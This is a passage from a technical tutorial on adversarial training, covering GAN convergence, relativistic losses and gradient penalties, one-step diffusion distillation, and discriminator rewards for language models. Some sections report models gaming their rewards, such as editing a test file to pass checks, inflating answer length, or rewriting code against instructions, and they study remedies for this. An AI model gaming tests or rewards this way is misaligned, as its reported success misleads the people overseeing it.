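Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the game converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training adjusts $p_g$ directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks instead, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out that the proof doesn't carry over to this case because it relies on convexity.

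### A game with one parameter per player

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a very small example of what can go wrong. In its "Dirac-GAN", every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is a straight line through the origin, $s(x) = \psi x$. The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$.

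With a high score meaning "real", $V$ equals a constant plus $\log\sigma(-\psi\theta)$. (The paper uses the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the result.) Near the solution, gradient steps of very small size follow

$$\dot\theta = \tfrac12\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = -\tfrac12\theta.$$

Suppose $\theta$ starts to the right of 0. The discriminator develops a negative slope, and the generator moves $\theta$ left in response. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so $\theta$ overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. The eigenvalues of this system are $\pm i/2$. Their real part is zero, so the generator and discriminator circle the solution forever at a constant distance.

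If both players update simultaneously with a finite step size $h$, they spiral away from the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$. At $h = 0.1$, they circle the solution about eight times in 1,000 steps and end up about 3.5 times as far away as they started. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. If the players take turns instead, they stay in a stable cycle as long as the steps are small.

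The cause is that nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero once the generator is right. As *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains, any slope left at that point moves the generator away again on its next update. Mescheder and colleagues analyzed a penalty on the slope at real data points, which they named R1:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\lVert\nabla_x s(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

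In the Dirac-GAN this equals $\gamma\psi^2/2$, so the discriminator's equation becomes $\dot\psi = -\tfrac12\theta - \gamma\psi$. The eigenvalues are now

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}.$$

Both have a negative real part for any positive $\gamma$, so the pair spirals inward if the steps are small enough. While the pair rotates, each step multiplies the squared distance by about $1 - h\gamma + h^2/4$, which is below 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds $h/4$. At $h = 0.1$, a penalty of $\gamma = 0.01$ is too weak, and the distance doubles in 1,000 steps. Over the same number of steps, it falls to about 2% of its starting value with $\gamma = 0.1$. With $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears and the distance falls practically to zero. A much larger penalty slows convergence, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator little guidance. With $\gamma = 10$,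 a generator that starts away from 0 still has about 8% of the distance left after 1,000 steps.

Real images pose a similar problem. They occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel patterns, and without a penalty, nothing makes the discriminator's slope vanish in the directions that lead off that surface. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training also converges for general networks with either R1 or R2, which applies the same penalty to generated samples. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data, the discriminator can detect any deviation, the learning rates are small, and training starts close to the solution.

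The slope that a gradient penalty targets can affect whether training converges. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, pushes the discriminator's slope toward 1 instead of 0. It fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, although it has often worked well in practice.

### Mode collapse and the relativistic loss

Training can converge and still fail if the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output, or *modes*, that the real data contain. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator is trained too long while the discriminator is not updated, it may map many noise inputs to the same image.

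*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan et al., 2025) traces mode collapse to the form of the classic GAN loss, which trains the discriminator only to separate real samples from generated ones. If one boundary separates them all, the generator can lower its loss by moving every generated sample just past that boundary, without having to spread them over the different modes.

A data set of two equally common images, A and B, shows how the generator gets stuck. Suppose it produces two outputs, and the discriminator always gives its best response. With both outputs on A, $V$ is about −0.95. To cover B, one output has to pass through images that are neither A nor B, all of which the discriminator can recognize as fake. $V$ rises to −0.69 while the output is between A and B, and falls to its minimum of −1.39 only when the output reaches B. Because leaving A raises $V$ at first,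 a generator that follows the gradient keeps both outputs there.

The *relativistic loss*, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018, scores each generated sample against a real one. The discriminator maximizes, and the generator minimizes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(G(z))\big)\big].$$

In the example, the first output is paired with A and the second with B. When both outputs are on A, the discriminator can't separate the first pair but can separate the second. As the second output moves from A to B, the discriminator can still easily tell it from B, so the loss stays the same until the output reaches B.

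| Position of the two outputs | Classic loss | Relativistic loss, fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one on the way to B | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one on B | −1.39 | −0.69 |

With the barrier gone, training can escape the collapsed state. Huang and colleagues cite a general result by Sun and colleagues (2020) that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, while the relativistic loss has none.

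This doesn't guarantee full coverage. Gradient descent may still miss a path without a barrier, and a flat stretch gives it no direction. The example also uses a fixed pairing, whereas training draws new pairs for every batch. Averaged over all four possible pairs, the relativistic loss would go from −0.35 to −0.17 and then to −0.69, which brings back a barrier. The case for the relativistic loss therefore rests mainly on experiments.

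The relativistic loss also needs a gradient penalty, because it doesn't stop the players from circling on its own. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data point always scores 0, so subtracting its score doesn't change how the players move.

### What R3GAN showed

Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2 in a model they named R3GAN. They first tested the loss with a small network on StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible combinations are equally common, and researchers can use a digit classifier to count how many the generator produces.

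With both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations under the relativistic loss but only 693 under the classic loss, even though training with the classic loss was stable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true frequencies of the combinations was 0.08 with the relativistic loss and 0.93 with the classic loss. With R1 alone, training diverged early under either loss, and no value of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 prevented this for the relativistic loss.

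The last result is consistent with the theory. Either penalty is enough for the convergence proof, but the proof covers only the neighborhood of the solution, where generated samples look like real ones, so a penalty on real data also flattens the discriminator around generated samples. At the start of training, generated samples lie far from the data, and a powerful discriminator can be flat around real images and extremely steep around generated ones. In the runs that failed, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded, and R2 limits that gradient directly.

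To compare image quality, researchers mostly use the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). It passes real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs and records the network's internal features. With $\mu$ for the mean of these features and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, and subscripts for real and generated images,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

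Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so a generator with the right average but too little variety still gets a worse score.

On FFHQ-256, a set of 256-by-256-pixel face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. In shorter training runs that isolated the sources of the improvement, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, or 12.46 without its many special features. Adding the new loss to this stripped-down version improved the score only to 11.65, and modernizing the networks then lowered it to 7.05. The loss mattered mainly because it kept training stable enough for a simpler and more modern design.

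FID combines quality and variety in one number, so it can hide a loss of variety. *Recall* measures how much of the real data's range the generator covers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, R3GAN had a recall of 0.57, while StyleGAN-XL had a better FID but a recall of only 0.47. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a pretrained ImageNet classifier. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such discriminators improve FID, which relies on features similar to the classifier's, without improving results in studies with human viewers.

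### A procedure for training

These results suggest the following starting point for training a GAN from scratch.

1. Pair real and generated samples at random and use the relativistic loss. The generator's step should maximize $\log\sigma(s(G(z))-s(x))$, for the same reason that the classic generator uses the non-saturating loss.
2. Apply R1 and R2 at every discriminator step. When Huang's group applied them only once every eight batches, FID got slightly worse on photographs, and training on StackedMNIST failed completely.
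3. Search for $\gamma$ over a wide range. Huang's group started at 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and at 150 for FFHQ-256, and reduced the value tenfold during the early part of training.
4. Turn off momentum, which in the common optimizer Adam means setting $\beta_1$ to 0. Momentum keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier updates, which can push a rotating pair further outward. Adam's other averaging constant, $\beta_2$, also matters. The usual 0.999 caused instability on ImageNet, so Huang's group raised it gradually from 0.9 to 0.99.
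5. Leave out batch normalization. It makes an image's score depend on the other images in the batch, while the loss and the penalties treat each image separately.
6. Generate the final images from a running average of the generator's weights.

The exact penalties take a lot of compute for large models because they require the gradient of a gradient. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead added a little noise to an image, measured how much the score changed, and penalized the square of that change. They did this for only a quarter of each batch and saw no loss of quality. They also added a small penalty to keep scores centered near zero, since a relativistic loss depends only on differences between scores and would let them all drift together.

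The losses are a poor measure of progress, because a discriminator that has learned nothing has the same loss as one at the solution, which is $\log 4$ (about 1.39) for the classic loss and $\log 2$ (about 0.69) for the relativistic one. More useful quantities to log are the size of the discriminator's gradient on real and on generated samples, the gap between its average scores on the two, FID at regular intervals, and a measure of variety such as recall or a mode count. Images saved from the same noise inputs throughout training also show whether the generator is refining its outputs or only replacing them.

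| Failure | What the measurements look like | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The discriminator's gradient on generated samples explodes | Add R2, raise $\gamma$ or lower the learning rate |
| Circling | FID and the saved images keep changing without improving | Raise $\gamma$ or lower the learning rate |
| Mode dropping | Training is stable and single images look good, but recall or the mode count is low | Use the relativistic loss |
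| Discriminator overfitting | Its gradients on real and on generated samples drift apart in size | Distort real and generated images at random in the same ways |
| Co-adaptation of the two networks | The score gap stays wide and steady while FID gets worse | Change the features that the discriminator sees, or stop early |

This recipe, which R3GAN uses with convolutional networks, doesn't work for every architecture. When Lin, Yang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with the relativistic loss, R1 and R2, the model diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with an FID above 170. They suggest that the generator drifts because the loss constrains only the overall distribution of images, not which noise input produces which image.

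They therefore added a term proportional to $\lVert G(z)-z\rVert^2$, which favors the assignment that changes the noise least. With a well-chosen weight, this reduced the FID to about 54 after the same 20 passes through the data. The term also pushes the generator toward returning its input unchanged, so its weight has to shrink over time. After 100 passes, the FID was 29.4 with a constant weight and 8.5 with a shrinking one.

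Their largest standard model scored 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, generating each image in a single pass. That was a record among comparable one-step models, but *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since beaten it with a different approach, reporting 1.29 on the same benchmark.

### Making diffusion models faster

Most image and video generators today are *diffusion models*, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. Each step requires a full pass through a large network, so developers often train a faster student model to imitate the original, its teacher, in one or a few steps. A student trained to match its teacher's outputs point by point tends to produce blurry images, because it can't reproduce every detail in so few steps. Blur helps a discriminator identify generated images, so adding an adversarial loss pushes the student toward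 sharper outputs. Training these students has become the main use of adversarial losses in image and video generation.

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to a generator and discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each, both starting from the same pretrained diffusion model. Training the diffusion model directly against the discriminator led to collapse, so they first trained it to imitate its own multi-step outputs in one step. This gave blurry images but a usable starting point. They then trained it adversarially on real images and videos, without momentum and with an approximate form of R1.

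The resulting model generates two seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels in a single step. Some outputs look more realistic than those of the original model with 25 steps, but they follow the prompt less closely and more often contain distorted shapes. The adversarial phase was short. On images, the researchers kept the checkpoint saved after 350 generator updates, before quality began to decline. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses a similar method to restore low-quality video in one step.

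R1 alone was enough here, although it failed on StackedMNIST. This is probably because a pretrained generator already produces samples fairly close to the data, which is the case the convergence proof covers. A recipe that works for fine-tuning may therefore not work for training from scratch.

Other projects have adopted R3GAN's combination of a relativistic loss and gradient penalties. *GAS* (2025) uses it to train a faster sampling procedure for diffusion models. *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) uses it, with penalties on both real and generated images, to synthesize PET brain scans from MRI scans.

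Developers also have to decide which examples the discriminator should treat as real. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) compares outside photographs with images from an eight-step teacher, and uses the teacher's images to train a two-step student. A teacher can supply matching images for any prompt, but the discriminator then rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's flaws, a limit that real images don't impose.

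Most of these systems combine the adversarial loss with other objectives. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026), for example, adds two losses that keep the student close to its teacher, partly for stability. Li, You and Huang (2026) show in *ROAD* that an adversarial loss can be enough by itself. They trained one-step versions of two widely used image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against real images. SDXL's FID fell from 19.3 for the original multi-step model to 11.0 for the one-step version, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's fell from 18.0 to 13.7.

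Their experiments also show how a run with a fixed anchor can deteriorate. The discriminator processes each image through a pretrained vision network, whose features pass through a random mixing step before scoring. When the researchers kept the same random mixture throughout, FID improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly got worse. The score gap stayed at about 5, which suggested that the discriminator was working well, but it fell to about 0 when they gave the discriminator a new random mixture. The discriminator had learned to separate real from generated images only through the original mixture, and the generator had adapted to that mixture too.

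Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps largely prevented the decline and improved the best FID from 14.5 to 12.1. Two standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator barely helped, with best scores of 14.5 and 14.4. A stronger gradient penalty, which limits each of the discriminator's local scores instead of only their average, further improved the best FID to 11.0. A larger vision network made results worse, so using a more capable discriminator doesn't always help.

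Li and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best FID from each run, so these scores don't show how a run ends. FID results also conflict with other measures of quality. The one-step SDXL has a far better FID than the original, but models that predict human preferences score the two nearly the same. Among the one-step versions of SDXL in the comparison, Hyper-SDXL has the worst FID, 33.7, and the highest predicted preference.

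## Training a language model against a discriminator

A language model samples each word from a discrete vocabulary, and the discriminator's gradient can't pass through that sampling step the way it passes through the pixels of a generated image. Trainers therefore use the discriminator's score as a reward and update the language model with a policy gradient.

As with other rewards, the model needs some reasonably good samples to begin with. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, so when the discriminator can hardly tell eight answers apart, the tiny differences between their scores still become full-sized advantages, and the update is mostly noise.

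Discriminators were first used this way in control tasks. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains an agent from recordings of an expert when no reward function is given. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for behavior the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Plain copying trains an agent only on situations the expert encountered, so a small error can lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes larger errors. GAIL trains the agent in the situations its own actions produce. Language models face the same problem because each word they write becomes part of the context for the next.

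### SPIN and its ceiling

SPIN (2024), short for self-play fine-tuning, gets around the blocked gradient by using the model as its own discriminator. The trainer starts with prompts and human answers. In each round, the current model $p_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$, and a new model $p_\theta$ learns to tell the human answer $y$ from $y'$ by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

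An answer's score is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Both answers are already fixed text, so the gradient passes through their probabilities and not through the sampling step. The new model then generates the answers for the next round.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each round ends at

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

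Suppose people give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the model does the reverse. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's probability of A goes from 20% to 50%, then 67%, then 74%. At 80%, the ratio in the formula is 1 for both answers, so the model can no longer distinguish human answers from its own, and training stops changing it.

That stopping point also limits how good the model can get, because the loss rewards only resemblance to the human answers. If a tenth of those answers are wrong, a model that matches them perfectly is wrong just as often.

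This kind of training can also fail long before it reaches the ceiling. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested a closely related procedure, which trained a model for three rounds to prefer an expert's answer to its own. On puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, accuracy was 40.4% after the first round, about the same as from training the model to copy the expert's answers, and then fell to about 32%. The expert's answers contained no worked reasoning, so neither method could show the model how to search for a solution.

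### Learning from a teacher's answers

Many developers want a small student model to imitate a commercial teacher model that returns text but not probabilities. They usually train the student to copy the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which instead trains the student on its own answers, with a discriminator comparing them to the teacher's.

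1. Collect the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts. Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Make the discriminator from a copy of the student, with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score $D$.
3. Warm up both models for one pass through the data. The student learns to copy the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
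4. Sample eight answers per prompt from the student, score them with the discriminator, and update the student with GRPO.
5. Pair each of these answers $y_S$ with the teacher's answer $y_T$ to the same prompt, and update the discriminator to minimize $-\log\sigma(D(y_T)-D(y_S))$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for two more passes through the data.

The pairwise loss in step 5 is the relativistic loss used for images, except that both items in a pair are answers to the same prompt. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with this loss scored 48.9 on LMSYS-Chat, compared with 47.9 when the discriminator classified each answer separately.

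To produce these scores, GPT-4o writes a reference answer, then rates it and the tested answer from 1 to 10. The score is the tested answer's percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the ratings are equal. The 14-billion-parameter student started at 50.0, and copying raised it to 50.6. GAD raised it to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. If the reference answer earned an 8, the GAD student's score would correspond to a rating of about 8.7 and the teacher's to about 8.6.

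Such a small difference doesn't show that the student surpassed its teacher. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, which favors lucky checkpoints. The student's answers also averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher, and the judging criteria include level of detail. The advantage over copying is better supported. In most comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers to the copying student's more than half the time. On three other sets of prompts, copying left the 14-billion-parameter student about the same or slightly worse, while GAD improved it on all three.

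The warm-up accounts for much of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the researchers removed one half of it at a time.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | LMSYS-Chat | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

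Without its own warm-up, the student writes answers that the discriminator can easily recognize, so the scores carry little information about which answers are better. An untrained discriminator also gives poor feedback to a warmed-up student, and this setup did worse than copying alone. Roughly doubling the discriminator's size, to 7 billion parameters, lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

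GAD may also narrow the range of answers. In a small simulation, Chi and colleagues gave the teacher a distribution with several peaks and the student a single bell curve. Copying the teacher spread the student over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks it could reach. They consider this an advantage for a small student that can't match everything, but it is a drawback in a training loop that has to preserve variety.

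### Why the discriminator has to keep changing

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what score an ideal discriminator would give. Consider two possible answers, $i$ and $j$, to one prompt. If $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the distribution of student answers shown to the discriminator, a pair with $i$ from the teacher and $j$ from the student has probability $\tau_i q_j$. The reverse pair has probability $\tau_j q_i$. The loss is smallest when the discriminator's odds match these frequencies, which gives

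$$D_i-D_j=\log\frac{\tau_i/q_i}{\tau_j/q_j}.$$

The ideal score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. This score changes with every update to the student, even though the teacher's answers stay fixed.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. The score gap between A and B is $\log 4-\log\tfrac14=\log 16$, or about 2.77, so the student shifts toward A. If the discriminator is updated as the student improves, the gap shrinks. It reaches zero when the student also gives A 80% of the time, and if the student overshoots to 90%, B scores 0.81 higher than A. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring A 2.77 higher than B, and the student would eventually give only A.

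Real discriminators also give unreliable scores to kinds of answers that neither the teacher nor the student produced while the discriminator was training. Chi and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator for two passes against a fixed student and then freezing it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the researchers kept updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

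A discriminator constantly updated on only the student's latest answers can forget earlier kinds of bad answers, which the student might produce again. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which covers about 16 steps, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on fresh answers. Game-playing programs keep old opponents for a similar reason.

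In the two-answer example, suppose the pool comes from a time when the student gave A and B equally often. Mixing it half and half with the current answers gives $q = 0.35$ for A and $0.65$ for B. The gap falls to

$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65}=\log 7.43\approx 2.01.$$

The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less strongly to a single batch. The pool also introduces a bias. If the student reached the teacher's 80% while the pool was still evenly split, A would still score 0.77 higher than B, pushing the student past that target until newer answers replaced the old ones. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate, assuming that it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

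Their experiments suggest the trade is worthwhile. They trained one student from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family on GPT-5-Chat's answers, and had three models judge the results on four sets of prompts. Averaged over the four sets, the pool improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The pool did better in all 24 individual comparisons, although these aren't independent because they share students and prompts.

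Ma's group also saw smaller gains from GAD than its inventors did. According to one judge, their Qwen student averaged 42.6 with GAD, 42.5 with copying and 43.9 with the pool. No student averaged 50 or more with any judge.

The researchers also tracked how often the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer before each update. Its accuracy fell below chance six times in 748 updates with GAD and once with the pool. This is weak evidence that the pool is more stable, because it comes from a single run. The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90% in both versions, so the students remained easy to tell apart from the teacher.

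### A critic that reasons before it decides

A discriminator that outputs a single number may miss an error that takes several steps to find. Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), instead uses a critic that reasons in words. The critic receives an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, unlabeled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, but the critic judges only the answer, so the model can learn to reason even if the expert's reasoning is unavailable.

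One language model plays both the critic and the answerer, and learns both roles through reinforcement learning. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for a mistake, so calling a tie has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The answerer gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the rewards would be random. If the critic calls a tie for every answer in a group, the rewards are equal and the group causes no update.

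| Task and model size | Copying the expert | RARO | Training with a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% correct | 54.4% correct | 57.7% correct |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% correct | 57.5% correct | 66.2% correct |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% wins against the expert's poem | 25.0% wins | Not available |

The critic's job is easier on the two mathematical tasks than it would be in most areas without a verifier, because puzzle solutions are easy to check and, for other mathematics questions, the critic can compare the model's final answer with a correct one. Poetry is a better test of the intended use. In training on poetry, the rewards for both roles oscillated, although the quality of the poems, as judged by GPT-5, rose overall.

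Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on general mathematics. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for plain copying. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy to 35.9%, because the critic then labeled everything a tie. Judging answers singly instead of in pairs lowered it to 36.9%, and removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%.

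Removing the store of past answers, which normally supplies half of the critic's training examples, reduced accuracy the most, to 35.4%. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely as the model cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and eventually the critic defaulted to ties. Ma and colleagues' runs without such a store showed only occasional dips, so the importance of old answers seems to depend on the setup.

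### Learning style instead of quality

A discriminator can use any difference between expert and model answers to tell them apart, including differences unrelated to quality. If experts write short paragraphs and the model writes lists, the discriminator can separate them by formatting alone. The model then earns reward for changing its formatting, whether or not its answers improve.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator to train a language model to write stories. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. The researchers then had another language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the summaries. Training became more stable and the stories earned higher rewards. This remedy requires the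 trainer to know which features matter.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator to score written solutions to questions that have a definite answer. Labeling every expert solution as good and every model solution as bad would teach the discriminator to recognize who wrote a solution, so they included both expert and model writing under each label.

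| Label | Expert's writing | Model's writing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Original solutions | Solutions that reach the expert's answer |
| Bad | Solutions with errors inserted | Solutions that reach a different answer |

Comparing answers in this way raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 31% to 56%. Adding the corrupted expert solutions did little to improve training further, but it made the discriminator better at choosing among several attempts. The full method raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

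Fanconi and colleagues compare the model's answer with the expert's, which is a check against an anchor, although they describe their method as needing no external verifier. When they rewarded correct final answers directly, the models did better than with the learned reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A trainer who has reliable final answers should therefore start by rewarding matches to them. The learned reward is more useful for ranking attempts at questions without a known answer and for locating the step where a solution goes wrong.

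The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model is improving. The discriminator may reach high accuracy by using a shortcut. In a robot-control experiment in *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), it reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the robot's success rate didn't rise. As with images, accuracy near 50% can mean either that the model has succeeded or that the discriminator has stopped working, so Fanconi's group treats it as a good sign only if the model's accuracy on held-out questions is also rising.

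### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Sensitivity to style can be useful if something else checks correctness. Damani and colleagues multiply the two signals:

$$R(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the verifier}]\times D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ came from the human examples. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks, and a correct answer earns more if it resembles human work.

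The first task was fixing faulty programs. Training on unit tests alone taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The combined reward raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, about as much as the tests alone did, and kept the changes close in size to human fixes.

In story writing, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. When its verdict was the only reward, more than half of the trained model's stories took on an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Training on the combined reward kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of the human stories. It also raised the trained model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate from training on the verdict alone. A different, stronger judge determined these win rates.

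The third experiment used a flawed verifier. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but it could also pass by editing the test file. Another model had written the examples to imitate, and it cheated this way in 10% of them. The model being trained cheated almost always when the test result was its only reward. With the combined reward, it cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

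The formula for a GAN's best discriminator explains how this discriminator can discourage cheating. If cheats make up 10% of the examples and 90% of the model's passing outputs, a cheat scores $0.1/(0.1+0.9)=0.1$ and an honest solution scores 0.9. While cheats are still rare in the model's outputs, the discriminator doesn't penalize them, and an edited test file always passes. This fits the training run, in which cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. The formula doesn't explain why the rate ended so far below the 10% in the examples.

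Multiplying the signals instead of adding them can make honest attempts earn more than cheats. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and cheats always pass, and the scores are 0.9 for honest attempts and 0.1 for cheats. With multiplication, an honest attempt earns $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ on average, and a cheat earns $1\times0.1=0.1$. With addition, both earn the same average reward, since $0.2+0.9=1.1$ and $1+0.1=1.1$. In the experiments, adding the signals worked about as well as multiplying them for program repair but did worse on the puzzles with the editable test file.

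A KL penalty could not replace the discriminator. Damani and colleagues first trained the model to copy the examples, then rewarded it for passing the tests, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copying model. At every penalty strength they tried, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. They suggest the penalty failed because it compares probabilities token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's wording.

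## Playing against copies of oneself in games with fixed rules

The rules of a game determine who won, so a model can train without human examples or a learned judge, playing itself as often as the hardware allows. But a result only compares the two players, and when both are versions of the same model, winning may take little skill.

### How search produces a better training target

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play Go, then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, start with a network that has random parameters and repeat these steps:

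1. For a position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves with a high probability, a high average value and few earlier visits. At the first new position, the network estimates the value, and the search adds it to the averages of the moves that led there. If the game has ended, the rules supply the value.
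3. The share of simulations that passed through each move gives a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program draws its move from them.
4. At the end of the game, the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. The trainer adjusts the network to reduce
$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$
The first term trains the value estimate toward the result, the second trains the move probabilities toward the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small.
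6. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to capturing a pawn, 0.3 to a quiet move and 0.1 to a retreat. After a few simulations of the capture, the search reaches a reply that traps the queen, and the network rates that position as bad. Later simulations mostly try the quiet move, and the moves' final shares of the simulations are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term of the loss pushes the network's raw score for each move in proportion to $\boldsymbol{\pi}-\mathbf{p}$, which is −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The network gradually learns to give the quiet move a higher probability without searching, so later searches can use their simulations on harder choices.

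The network didn't predict that the queen would be trapped, but it rated the position as bad once it was on the board. The search uses this gap between producing and checking, which Song and colleagues also measured in language models, to turn extra computation into better training data.

This process relies on finished games because the rules determine their results. At first, the network's value estimates are almost random, so only searches that reach the end of a game give reliable values. Once the network can judge positions near the end, searches from slightly earlier positions can use those judgments. Search offers much less protection when the network makes the same error throughout the tree.

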